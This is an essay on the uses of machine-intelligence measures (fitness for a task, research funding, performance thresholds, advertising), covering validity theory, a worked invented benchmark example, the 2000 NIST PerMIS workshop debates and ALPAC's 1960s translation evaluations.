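# What a measure of machine intelligence is for: judging fitness for a task, funding research, setting performance levels and advertising

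## Four uses of an intelligence measure and what each requires

A measure of machine intelligence is a procedure that assigns a number, grade or rank to an artificial system's intelligence, or to some part of it, such as the ability to recognise speech or write computer programs. Most measures assess only behaviour. In a survey of the field, Hernández-Orallo (2014) distinguished three common arrangements: people judge the system, the system works through a set of problems, or it plays matches against other systems. The Turing test uses a human judge, who converses with a hidden machine and a hidden human and tries to tell them apart. Chess ratings come from matches, and most figures that developers publish today come from sets of problems.

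People want measures of machine intelligence for at least four reasons. Buyers want to know whether a system can do a given job. Funders have to choose which research to pay for. Regulators, employers and developers' own safety staff set levels that a system must reach, or stay below, before they allow something. Advertisers want customers to prefer one product to another. This grouping is not standard, though buyers, sponsors and researchers already wanted different things from such measures at a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2000. But a single published number tends to be used for all four purposes. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes AI in current debate as a research subject, a business product and something onto which people project hopes and fears, and describes benchmarks as significant in each role, mostly without evidence that they measure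 what their names suggest.

### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark for machine learning, where programs learn from examples: a problem that specifies what the system has to predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The system has to name the digit in each image, and the metric is the share of evaluation images it labels correctly.

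The score is the number that results. In the simplest case it is the share of tasks solved. Hernández-Orallo gives a more general form, the average-case performance of a system:

Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(μ)]

Here μ runs over the tasks, R(μ) is the system's result on task μ, E is the average over repeated attempts, and p(μ) is the task's weight. Counting every task equally is also a choice of weights. Someone whose work contains the same tasks in other proportions would need different weights, and could find that a different system scores highest.

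A test score is usually taken to indicate performance beyond the tasks in the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a system's error on the evaluation data as an estimate of its expected error on new cases from the same source. The estimate holds if the evaluation data are independent of the system, the items are drawn independently from one population, and there are enough items. They add that weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes sufficient.

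Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data, breaks the condition of independence. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Hernández-Orallo describes a milder version of the problem that can occur without a leak. When researchers know the problem set beforehand, they build what they have learnt from it into the system, and he concludes that such benchmarks evaluate the researchers. That conclusion seems too strong for a test whose problems stay secret, but it explains why he prefers very large problem sets or programs that generate new problems.

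A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Current methods get about 99.87% of the digits in MNIST right, and researchers regard this saturated benchmark as solved.

The last term is harness, the software around a model during a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A language model alone only produces text, so to repair a program it needs other software to open files, run commands and pass the output back. Two laboratories can therefore honestly report different scores for the same model if they use different harnesses.

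### Validity belongs to a use

Educational testers asked what a score is good for long before computer scientists did. They use the term validity for how far the evidence supports reading a score in a given way for a given use. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, insisted that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them, not to the test itself. AERA, APA and NCME, three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, have jointly published *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966. The Standards apply the same principle and reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". A school may use a mathematics test to place a pupil in a course, to award a diploma or to advise a college on admission. Each use needs its own evidence because each rests on a different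 claim about the pupil.

Messick names two main ways a score can mislead. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the ability in question, or it may pick up things that have nothing to do with that ability. A reading passage that some candidates already know gives them invalidly high scores, which is effectively contamination. A history exam written in very difficult prose gives poor readers invalidly low scores. Messick adds that the difficult prose is no longer a defect if the purpose is only to predict performance in a job that itself demands hard reading. Similarly, a clumsy harness distorts an assessment of the underlying model, but it belongs in the test if the buyer will run the model in that harness.

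What, then, would it take to justify a particular use? The usual answer today comes from the argument-based approach of Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt it to benchmarks in four steps:

1. State the inference that the score is supposed to support.
2. List the conditions under which the inference would hold.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
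4. Cut the inference down to what the evidence supports, and go round again if necessary.

In the formula M ∧ A → I, a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. For example, a system's score of 75% on a benchmark supports the inference that it will handle 75% of the letters in a particular office only with assumptions that are not part of the score. These include that the benchmark tasks resemble the letters, that the office will use a comparable harness, and that the grader and the office agree on what a good letter is.

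Validity in this sense comes in degrees, as Messick (1990) stressed in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, and new findings can strengthen or weaken it. Messick (1979) held in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* that evidence can settle whether a test measures what its users think it measures, but that whether they should use it for a proposed purpose is an ethical question that depends on the consequences.

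Researchers who evaluate AI have been slow to take this up. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) finds that research explicitly assessing the validity of AI benchmarks is still limited, and warns that a benchmark's stated goal can sound like the user's purpose while the tasks measure something else. A general-purpose label makes this worse. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, reports the objection that such a label misrepresents models' performance and so invites their misuse. The marking can also introduce a mismatch. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines widely used benchmarks for agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, and argues that an agent's score of 82% does not establish that it has 82% of the intended capability. Several of these benchmarks mark answers by a fixed rule, and nobody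 has assessed quantitatively whether the rule captures the ability. The scores may still be right, but anyone who relies on them is assuming that it does.

### What a buyer, a funder, a level-setter and an advertiser need

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, describe the buyer's problem as whether a device can perform a particular task that someone needs done, and if so how well. The buyer needs to answer this capability question to decide whether to buy, keep looking, or leave the work to people. To answer it, the buyer compares the system's success rate on their own tasks with a reliability bar, the share of attempts that must succeed before they count the system as able to do the task.

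A buyer needs to know a system's cost as well as its success rate, and Bieger and colleagues complain that evaluators too often concentrate on accuracy and neglect time, energy and other resources. If one attempt costs c, checking the result costs k, attempts are independent, and the buyer tries again after each failure, the expected cost of one good result is (c + k)/p, where p is the success rate. This assumes that checking catches every failure. When it doesn't, accepting a system that fails unnoticed at work usually costs more than passing over an adequate one.

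A funder decides about systems that do not exist yet. A high score today is weak evidence for that decision, since the line of research behind it could as easily be near its end as promising. The funder needs to know how fast scores are improving and how much room for improvement remains. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, draws a related distinction between a system's problem-solving score at a given moment, S(t), and the rate at which the score changes, S′(t). He is writing about learning within a single system, and proposes calling the score skill and the rate intelligence. That interpretation may not apply to a research group's successive systems, but the arithmetic does, so a funder needs scores from more than one of them to estimate the rate of improvement.

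Funders did much to create the modern benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace it to the US defence research agency DARPA, which had paid for grand promises in the 1960s, found it hard to tell whether anyone had made progress, and in the late 1980s adopted common tasks with public training data and unseen test data. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne with restarting American funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, and think no other sort of programme could have won money at the time. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, reported the claim that the agency's evaluations had significantly raised task performance, but noted that these controlled laboratory tests made very strong assumptions. A funder's worst error is probably to drop a young approach because its score is low, since nobody then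 finds out what it would have become. Funding a stalled approach for another year wastes money, but the next test reveals that mistake.

An expected performance level, or threshold, is a score or ability, fixed before testing, on which a decision depends. Setting one requires a cut-off and two error rates: how often a system below the level would pass, and how often a system above it would fail. With a given number of tasks, moving the cut-off lowers one rate and raises the other. Which error is worse depends on what passing leads to. If passing allows a system to drive a lorry, the dangerous error is to pass a bad driver. If the level marks a harmful ability, and reaching it triggers safeguards, the dangerous error is to judge a system below the level when it is above it.

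Averages may be the wrong summary here. Hernández-Orallo also defines worst-case and best-case performance, the lowest and highest results over the set of tasks. Something near the worst case seems right for deciding whether a system may act alone, and something near the best case for judging a harmful ability, because a malicious user can pick the tasks on which the system is strongest. The cut-off needs to be fixed beforehand because someone who has seen the results can choose it to produce the verdict they want.

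Finally, an advertiser wants to influence someone else's decision. The claim is comparative, so the evidence has to compare the system with named rivals and disclose the versions, the harness, the number of attempts, the date and who ran the test. In one respect, this use requires less than the others. Wang points out that comparison is more fundamental than measurement, since one system can be better than another even where no natural unit exists. He also observes that such an order may be partial, with some pairs of systems that nobody can rank, and a slogan is too short to explain this.

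The typical fault in advertising is selective reporting, which means publishing the best of several results without saying how many there were. Suppose that two systems are equally good and that each of five independent tests is equally likely to favour either one, with no ties. The chance that at least one test favours the advertiser's system is 31 in 32. Academics also report selectively. Hernández-Orallo describes how researchers who tested learning programs on a well-known public repository of datasets picked a few of the datasets and a few competitors, and put little effort into finding the competitors' best settings. When customers believe a false claim of superiority, they are the first to be harmed.

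### Adequacy, diagnostic and performance evaluation

By the 1990s, researchers in language technology had their own classification of evaluations, which is still the closest published counterpart to the four uses. Hirschman and Thompson, in *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing*, distinguish three kinds of evaluation by their goals. Adequacy evaluation determines whether a system is fit for a purpose, how well it will do what a prospective user requires, and at what cost. It is modelled on the tests that consumer organisations run on cars or appliances. Diagnostic evaluation shows where a system succeeds and fails across the possible kinds of input, mainly for its developers. Performance evaluation measures one or more specific areas to compare rival systems or successive generations of the same system, and it serves developers and the managers of research programmes.

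In Hirschman and Thompson's scheme, adequacy evaluation serves the buyer and performance evaluation serves the funder. Diagnostic evaluation, which helps developers find faults, matches none of the four uses, because a diagnostic profile does not by itself support a purchase, grant, permission or sale. Thresholds and advertising have no category of their own in the scheme, though a rating against a fixed standard such as human performance counts as performance evaluation.

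They also warn that a method designed for one purpose may not suit another. A developer's test suite may list every construction in a language once, regardless of how often each occurs, so a buyer learns little from the raw profile. A buyer may care most about how easily the system adapts to local needs, which neither diagnostic nor performance methods of the time were likely to measure. In information retrieval, they distinguish the criterion (what one wants to know in the abstract, such as precision), the measure (the percentage of retrieved documents that are relevant) and the method (averaging that percentage over a number of test queries). People with different purposes can agree on the criterion and still need different measures. Hirschman, in *Human Language Evaluation*, accordingly listed why to evaluate before what and how.

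The common evaluations of the period were all performance evaluations. Hirschman and Thompson attribute this partly to funding, because the US agency behind some of them cared more about technology than applications. The funder's needs therefore influenced which measures were available, and buyers had to use those. The evaluations had drawbacks even for the funder. Running them regularly took effort away from the underlying research, comparisons could mislead when one team had worked harder on its system or relied on proven techniques, and a good score could become more important than good research.

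### An invented example with 200 tasks

In this invented example, a benchmark has 200 tasks. Systems A and B each attempted every task once last year and once this year, in the same harness. Before seeing any results, a buyer picked out the 20 tasks that resemble its own work. The buyer requires a success rate of 80%.

| Tasks solved | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 tasks, this year | 150 (75%) | 130 (65%) |
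| All 200 tasks, a year earlier | 148 (74%) | 90 (45%) |
| The 20 tasks like the buyer's, this year | 9 (45%) | 17 (85%) |
| The other 180 tasks, this year | 141 (78%) | 113 (63%) |

The advertiser of A can fairly say that A beats B by ten percentage points on the 200 tasks, if it discloses the conditions. A rough 95% interval for the lead is 1 to 19 points, assuming the two results are independent. A is therefore probably ahead on this mix of tasks, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

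The funder looks at how much each system improved over the year. A gained 2 tasks, which is indistinguishable from no progress, and B gained 40. B also has more room to improve, with 70 tasks left against A's 50, and at the present pace would overtake A in about six months. The funder therefore backs B, although last year's scores alone, 74% for A and 45% for B, would have favored A. However, a jump of 20 points would also be expected if the test problems had been in B's training data, and only new tasks can rule that out.

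On the buyer's kind of task, B wins by 17 to 9, and A's overall lead comes entirely from tasks that the buyer does not have. The overall ranking depends on the mix of tasks, which the weights in Hernández-Orallo's formula represent. The buyer's kind of task makes up 10% of the benchmark. If that share rose above 28% and the success rates stayed the same, B would lead overall. By the formula (c + k)/p, A would be the cheaper source of good results only if an attempt with it, including checking, cost less than about 53% of what an attempt with B costs.

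B succeeded on 17 of 20 tasks, or 85%, which is above the required level, but 20 tasks are too few for the buyer to certify B. By the exact binomial method, the 95% interval for B's true success rate on such tasks runs from roughly 62% to 97%, so B could fail more than a third of the time or hardly ever. The interval for A is roughly 23% to 68%, so the buyer can reject A with some confidence.

Someone setting a performance level would face the same difficulty, because a pass mark can pass weak systems and fail strong ones. If passing requires at least 16 of the 20 tasks, a system whose true success rate is 70% passes about 24% of the time, while one whose true rate is 90% fails about 4% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 18 reduces the weaker system's chance of passing to about 4%, but increases the stronger system's chance of failing to about 32%. B, with 17, would pass at the first mark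 but not the second.

The buyer could make up for the small sample by using B's full score, 130 out of 200, only if the other 180 tasks predict success on the buyer's own. The table suggests they don't, since B does far better on the buyer's kind of task than on the rest, and A does far worse. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the general point with a developer's benchmark score and a firm's local study of reviewed memos. Each can be sound for its own purpose even if the two can't be combined into one argument, and the local evidence may replace the projection from the benchmark instead of confirming it. The buyer therefore needs more tasks of the right kind. If B kept solving 85% of them, it would take between 250 and 300 to lift the lower end of the interval above 80%, which is more tasks than the whole benchmark contains.

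## The NIST workshop of 2000: buyers, sponsors and researchers ask for a metric

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held the first workshop on Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems from 14 to 16 August 2000. DARPA, NASA and the engineers' association IEEE co-sponsored it. NIST's *2000 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'00) Workshop* lists three aims: to discuss how to measure performance, how to evaluate intelligence, and how to relate the two. The participants mostly used "intelligent system" to mean a robot, an unmanned vehicle or an automatic controller. Meystel and Messina collected the workshop's materials in *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems*.

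Researchers had wanted such a measure for some time. *How would you know an intelligent system if you saw one* (1989), a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, complained that researchers did not agree on what an intelligent system was or how to measure its intelligence. It proposed a definition and a measure, mainly to provoke debate. Researchers still had not agreed by 2000, but by then US government agencies were basing major programmes on intelligent machines.

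### What sponsors and buyers could not find out

*Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems*, by Evans and Messina, explains who needed a metric. Both worked in NIST's Intelligent Systems Division, which develops measurements and standards for manufacturers and government agencies. They had in mind programmes such as the Army's unmanned ground vehicles, NASA's rovers and the Department of Energy's robots for cleaning up waste. Without quantitative metrics, nobody could generally compare the results of this research, and sponsors could not adequately judge whether the results met their requirements. Potential users had no impartial reports like those the American magazine *Consumer Reports* publishes on household goods.

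Without a metric, sponsors also could not establish exactly what earlier programmes had achieved, so they might fund the same work again. Research teams built whole systems from scratch, including parts unrelated to their research, because they could not reliably identify the best existing components. Sponsors had no objective way to assess rival groups' claims for a new application before committing money.

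The engineer Alex Meystel drafted the workshop's white paper, NIST's *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, and more than twenty others edited it or added to it. The paper starts from two practical problems. A commercial buyer has to decide which of several intelligent systems will perform best in the buyer's own application, and an engineer assembling a system from existing components has to decide which component suits it. These decisions call for different evidence, because the buyer can try the whole product on the job, while the engineer has to predict how a part will behave inside a system that does not exist yet. Much of the argument before the workshop came from this difference.

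Meystel conducted that argument by letter with the workshop's advisory board, and *The Preliminary Discussions* reproduces the exchange. In March 2000 John Cherniavsky of the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research in the United States, read the draft and asked what the metrics were for. Were they meant for something like TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where every team searches the same documents for the same queries and the organisers compare the results? Cherniavsky said he liked such limited tests, including DARPA's tests of speech understanding, because the larger questions about intelligence were so controversial. Those who replied gave several incompatible answers to his question.

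Thomas Whalen, another correspondent, thought end users want a system they can trust. If the designers can specify all of its behaviour in advance, it needs no autonomy, and the intelligence stays with the design team. If they can't, either the machine must be intelligent enough to be trusted in circumstances nobody foresaw, or someone has to watch it.

### The vector of performance and the vector of intelligence

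The white paper proposes measuring two vectors. A vector here is an ordered list of quantities that nobody has yet combined into a single quantity.

The vector of performance records what the system does, in the terms of its specification. One of Meystel's examples is an artificial climate system for a hotel. To use invented figures, the specification might require a temperature between 20 and 22 degrees, humidity between 40% and 50%, and energy use of no more than 100 kilowatt-hours a day. These limits define a target zone. Engineers test the system, record its values and determine the degree to which it belongs to the zone. A controller that keeps the rooms at 21 degrees and 45% humidity but uses 104 kilowatt-hours a day is just outside the zone. According to the NIST white paper, control engineers already made such comparisons routinely for single subsystems, but nobody had given much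 thought to combining the vectors of many subsystems into one for the whole machine.

The vector of intelligence is supposed to describe the abilities behind that performance. Meystel and his contributors gave 25 sample coordinates, including how far back the system's memory reaches, how many objects it can store, how far ahead it plans, how quickly it responds, and at how many levels of detail it represents the world. A few describe the problem or the user more than the machine, such as the number of variables to consider and the cost function (the formula for what the user wants to minimise).

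A larger value is not always better. A system that links each object in its memory to very many others may solve problems more slowly, so the white paper adds a further coordinate for the ability to choose the right number of links. Adding up the 25 values could therefore give a machine a higher rating for a property that makes it worse. The white paper draws a comparison with building codes, which specify how thick a structural member must be. The thickness matters because the member has to support weight, and the goal is to keep the building from collapsing. Similarly, each coordinate of intelligence needs evidence that connects it to some performance that people want.

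Several correspondents doubted that the list provided such evidence. Sukhan Lee praised its breadth but could not see how to turn it into a measure, and thought that so many features might hide how a system generates intelligence. Paul Davis pointed out that memory and processing speed sounded like further measures of performance. He suggested distinguishing internal capabilities from external ones, and Meystel welcomed this as a description of his two vectors. Larry Reeker of NIST wanted a theory that connected the two vectors. If engineers know how a learning component represents its situation and reacts to a certain type of problem, they should be able to predict how well it will do on such problems, and then relate the figures for all the components to the performance of the whole. With such a theory, engineers could have used the vector of intelligence to forecast results on jobs that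 nobody has tried, which the vector of performance does not allow.

The white paper also gives a reason not to buy an intelligent machine at all. A simple thermostat may keep a room within the required temperature range. A more intelligent one may start adjusting the humidity, looking for patterns in the operator's recent commands and doing other things the user does not need. If it neglects the temperature meanwhile, the user will reasonably question the value of its intelligence. The paper recommended simple controllers wherever the user can specify the job completely, and intelligent ones for problems that are unclear at the start and change during operation.

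### Whether a difference in intelligence has a price

One of the workshop's questions was what follows if two systems have the same vector of performance but different vectors of intelligence, and whether the difference can be stated in dollars.

Suppose that two climate controllers both keep a hotel inside its target zone. Controller L learns from the guests' adjustments. Controller F follows fixed rules, and an engineer charges $4,000 to rewrite them whenever the building changes. The two are otherwise the same, including in running costs. L is worth up to $8,000 more than F to an owner who expects to alter the building twice during the controller's life, and nothing extra to an owner who expects no alterations. The difference in intelligence can therefore be priced only for a particular owner with a particular forecast. Lawrence Fogel had made a similar point in a message that the white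 paper includes. He argued that there can be no absolute metric because a task may be of great value to Mr A and little to Mr B.

Whalen answered that it depends on whether the vector of performance includes cost. If it doesn't, the more intelligent system will sometimes be more expensive and sometimes cheaper. If it includes cost, benefit and risk, along with the effects on third parties, then nothing else is economically interesting. Davis thought that two machines might have the same vector of performance only because the testers had used too few tasks. This limits Whalen's point, because a buyer who has tested every task that will come up has no further use for the vector of intelligence, but hardly any buyer has done that. For other buyers, the vector of intelligence is a kind of insurance against untested tasks, and it is worth paying for only if the measured abilities predict performance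 on them.

In the white paper's design problem, the designer starts from the performance that the customer requires and chooses the lowest-cost set of abilities that would deliver it. Intelligence adds to the cost, so the designer has no reason to include more of it than the job needs.

### Meystel's reusable measure and Freeman's reply

Meystel nevertheless wanted a measure of intelligence that did not depend on the application. He told Cherniavsky that contests such as TREC were too specialised, because they measured how well a complete package did one task and not how well it would do another. Programs for data mining, document search and speech understanding all contain parts that group information, search for patterns and recognise them. If engineers could measure these parts separately, they could reuse the good ones and stop paying for "new" software every time the application changed.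 Meystel had studied and admired the TREC results, but he could not tell from them whether any of the search systems contained something he could use in the vision system of an autonomous vehicle.

Meystel expected robots to develop as metal-cutting machines had. About forty years earlier, engineers had designed a separate electrical control system for each type of metal-cutting machine, and later they realised that one kind of programmable controller could run them all. Meystel thought that the part common to all robots would consist of a few basic operations, such as searching, focusing attention and grouping, which the machine would repeat at successive levels of detail. For each field of application, engineers would add a translator between the language of that field and the language of the common part.

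His correspondents were not convinced. Kanayama insisted on defining the problem first, because a team of unmanned vehicles that is good at clearing mines may be poor at playing football. Whalen observed that many people are superb at Meystel's basic operations in one field and mediocre in others, and suspected that a component built for one field could not be used in another without changes. Davis expected a measurement across many kinds of problem to show how intelligence varied with context, unless someone averaged the results.

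Walter Freeman, who modelled the dynamics of brains, gave the shortest answer. He did not really object to the idea of a generic intelligence, but doubted that it could support any judgement stronger than that system A is smarter than system B. To justify that judgement, he wrote, "you have to say what each can do, at what cost". Meystel was pleased, since he thought being able to say that one system is smarter than another was already worth something, and he had no doubt that the comparison required stating what each could do and at what cost.

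So the correspondents agreed about what a buyer needs to know, but still disagreed about whether a component's score in one application predicts its value in another. Engineers could test this by taking components that scored well and badly in document search, installing each in a vehicle and seeing whether the order held. The correspondents argued instead from analogies with machine tools and human talent. Meystel's case seems stronger for saving engineers' time than for guiding a purchase. Even if a reusable measure worked, engineers would use it to choose which components to try first, and the customer would still want to see the finished machine do the job. Firms that build products on a general-purpose language model today buy something similar to Meystel's common component, and they have the same reason to test it on their own work.

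### Freeman's ratio with invented numbers

Freeman also proposed a formula. In his view nobody measures intelligence directly. People measure performance and infer intelligence from it. He therefore suggested benchmark tasks of graded difficulty, so that testers could establish a new system's competence and then challenge it with harder tasks. For each class of benchmark, he divided performance by cost:

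VI[n] = VP[n] / VC[n]

Here n is the class of benchmark, VP is performance on it, and VC is the time and money spent building the system. The result, VI, is a single number for each class. Freeman suggested three classes: classifying patterns, such as the smell of explosives among other odours; navigating natural surroundings; and understanding instructions in ordinary language. The ratio was meant to give a low score to a system that resembled "a machine gun to kill a fly".

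Suppose three explosives detectors each examine 100 samples, half of which contain explosives. Detector C is just an alarm that sounds for every sample. To combine time and money in one total, the sponsor counts a month of work as $10,000.

| Detector | Correct, out of 100 | Money spent | Months | Total cost | Correct per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | $700,000 | 10 | $800,000 | 120 |
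| B | 72 | $50,000 | 15 | $200,000 | 360 |
| C | 50 | $1,000 | 0 | $1,000 | 50,000 |

The ratio ranks the useless alarm first by a huge margin and the best detector last, because halving the cost raises the ratio as much as doubling the performance, and cost can fall almost to nothing. An airport that requires 90 correct answers has to apply that requirement first, which leaves only A. The ratio is useful for comparing systems that are all good enough. If A and B both got 100 right on an easier set of samples, A would indeed be the machine gun, with a ratio of 125 to B's 500.

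The ratio also doesn't show how much the additional correct answers cost. B's 72 correct answers cost about $2,800 each. The 24 more that A provides cost $600,000, or $25,000 each. Whether they are worth it depends on what happens when a detector misses a bomb, which no benchmark score measures.

The ratios also depend on the exchange rate between time and money. If the sponsor counts a month of delay as $100,000, A costs $1.7 million and B $1.55 million. Their ratios become about 56 and 46, and A moves ahead of B although neither detector has changed. Anyone publishing a ratio would therefore have to state the exchange rate.

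Freeman's denominator is the cost of construction, which is what a research sponsor pays, but someone who buys the thousandth copy of a detector pays its price and running costs. Fogel covered this better, writing that the worth of performance must include the cost of performing, which may be only the cost of operation or may extend to research, testing, purchase and installation. George Bekey proposed counting computing resources instead of dollars. In his view, if two systems solve the same benchmark, the more intelligent one does it faster, with a simpler program and less memory. He required all contestants to use the same type of computer and comparably competent programmers. The second condition is very hard to check, and if it isn't met, the test partly measures the programmers' skill.

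### The machine intelligence quotient

Some people still wanted a single number. Jabri, a member of the advisory board, proposed a spectrum of tasks of varying difficulty, something like an "MIQ test". MIQ stands for machine intelligence quotient, a term that Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, had used for household appliances. Fuzzy logic lets a controller reason with degrees, such as a load of washing that is fairly dirty. In Zadeh's sense, a washing machine that sets its own cycle this way has a higher MIQ than one with a fixed programme, a comparison that does not require a scale.

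Others tried to supply a metric. NIST's programme for the workshop lists a talk by Finkelstein on a method for evaluating the IQ of intelligent systems and another by Lee, Bang and Bien on measuring system intelligence from an engineering perspective. Bien and colleagues developed methods that rate a machine on several abilities and combine the ratings with a fuzzy integral, a kind of weighted average that also gives weights to groups of abilities, so that two overlapping abilities need not count twice.

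For example, suppose that learning and adaptation each have a weight of 0.5 alone but only 0.6 together, because they overlap, and that communication has a weight of 0.4. All three together have a weight of 1. A machine scores 0.8 for learning, 0.8 for adaptation and 0.3 for communication. It reaches 0.3 on all three abilities and a further 0.5 on the first two, so one common form of the integral gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60. An ordinary average with the three separate weights would give about 0.66. The integral accounts for the overlap, but someone still has to choose the weights. Reeker suggested multiplying a system's list of scores by a second list that describes the needs of the application, which also produces a single number, though a different one for each buyer.

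Another version of the quotient is for machines that people help to control. It estimates how much intelligence the whole task requires and subtracts the human operator's contribution. If a task requires 100 units and the operator supplies 30, the machine gets 70. If a redesigned machine takes over 20 of the operator's units, its score rises to 90, even if the output stays the same. An employer who wants to free operators for other work might find this number useful. The white paper similarly suggests that a climate system works better if its user has to adjust it less often. Yavnai, one of the contributors, preferred to measure autonomy directly, because users ask for autonomy and intelligence is only a means to it.

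There seems to be no evidence that any manufacturer advertised a product's machine intelligence quotient, although such a number looks ideal for advertising because it is short and higher is better. Japanese firms sold "fuzzy" washing machines around 1990, but the selling point was the word, not a score. *The Preliminary Discussions* barely mentions marketing, and none of its lists of uses puts it alongside research funding. Meystel asked Kanayama to imagine someone selling a standard "box" of intelligence to every maker of robots. A month later, answering Davis's joke about a computer that "really performs" because of its raw speed, Meystel called it silly to rely on "buzzwords from commercials" when a problem was poorly specified. Reeker warned that people misuse numbers because they are handy and seem clear, while the necessary qualifications are as tedious as an insurance policy. He was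 writing about measurement in general, but the warning applies to advertising too.

Evans and Messina wanted measures that were practical, unambiguous and easy to use. They did not expect a single measure to be enough, given the number of technologies and applications involved, and they advised against spending much time on analogies with human intelligence.

### Readiness levels and courses for rescue robots

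The workshop became a series, attended by researchers, developers and managers of research programmes. By the third meeting, announced in NIST's *2002 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'02) Workshop*, the organisers thought that rising expectations of intelligent systems had made quantitative evaluation more urgent.

Managers who have to decide whether a component is ready for the field commonly use a different scale, the technology readiness levels that NASA developed in 1995. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 9, the system has worked successfully in actual operation. A manager can base a decision on one of these levels, for example by refusing to put anything below level 6 into a vehicle. The scale measures maturity, which suits this kind of decision, but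 it doesn't rank systems by intelligence. An ordinary thermostat is at level 9, while a robot that learns in a laboratory may be at level 4.

Test courses for rescue robots came closer to what buyers had asked for. Evans and Messina had used the example of such a robot, which has to cross rubble and find survivors, to show how hard it is to say what a test measures. Its success may come partly from its wheels or tracks and only partly from its software. This doesn't matter to a fire service, which buys both together, but it matters a great deal to a sponsor of research on control software. The white paper's remedy was to compare controllers in identical bodies.

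The white paper mentions other problems with competitions. Chance can decide a single competition, so only the results of several are valid. Contestants may not face equally difficult problems in natural surroundings, and the problems tend to become much too easy in artificial ones. The white paper therefore calls for courses that are rich and changing but still reproducible. Evans and Messina saw that these aims conflict. A test bed may invite gaming, by which they meant solutions tailored to it, but it is unclear how anybody could reproduce a result without one.

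NIST built courses of this kind for urban search and rescue. They consist of three increasingly difficult arenas, yellow, orange and red. The yellow arena is a flat maze, the orange one adds ramps, stairs and a second level, and the red one is largely rubble. Robots look for simulated victims, some of which give off heat or sound. The builders can rearrange walls and debris between contests, which makes it harder to prepare a robot for one layout but also harder to compare scores from different contests. NIST later separated out individual obstacles, and ASTM International, a standards organisation, published standard test methods based on them. A fire service can use these to look up how a robot managed stairs of a given steepness, and ignore obstacles its robots will never meet.

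## Speech recognition and machine translation: measures that decided research funding

The narrow tests that Cherniavsky recommended to the NIST workshop came from language research. By then American agencies had used measures of language technology to decide whether to keep paying for machine translation in the 1960s, whether to extend a speech programme in 1976, and how to justify speech research again in the 1980s. According to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), most federal support for AI came from DARPA (at times called ARPA) and other parts of the Defense Department. One sponsor could therefore nearly halt research in a whole field by withdrawing its support.

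### How ALPAC's raters scored translations

In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had funded machine translation for about ten years. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two grounds on which an agency could support such work. It might be challenging research relevant to the agency's mission, or it might clearly promise early savings, better performance or an answer to an operational need. The committee concluded that the second, practical ground had motivated most of the spending. This conclusion probably mattered more than any score, because from then on the committee asked the questions a customer would ask.

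The committee found that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, so one of its members, the psychologist John Carroll, ran an experiment. He took six English translations of passages from a Russian book on machines and thought, three by people and three by computers. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all. His raters were 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 English speakers who read scientific Russian well. Each person rated one translation of every sentence, without knowing who or what had produced it.

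The raters first scored intelligibility from 1 to 9, without looking at the original. A 9 meant that the sentence read like ordinary text, a 5 meant that the general idea became clear only after considerable study, and a 1 meant that no amount of study would help.

Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. Raters first worked out what they could from the translation, then read the original, or a careful English version if they knew no Russian. They scored how much the original added to what they had understood, on a scale from 0 to 9, so a high score meant a bad translation. If a machine writes "the pressure falls as the valve opens" where the Russian author wrote that it rises, the translation deserves a 9 for intelligibility, but the original also deserves a 9 for what it adds, because it reverses the meaning.

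Such cases were rare. When Carroll averaged over sentences and raters, the two scores had an almost perfect inverse relationship. The more intelligible a translation was, the less the original added to it. The intelligibility scores alone are therefore enough to show the result. The undergraduates gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, and Carroll concluded that a reliable average needs a fairly large sample.

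ALPAC also drew on a reading test by the American Institutes for Research. People read uncorrected machine translations in physics 21% more slowly than human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When a human editor had corrected the machine output, reading was 11% slower and comprehension 13% lower.

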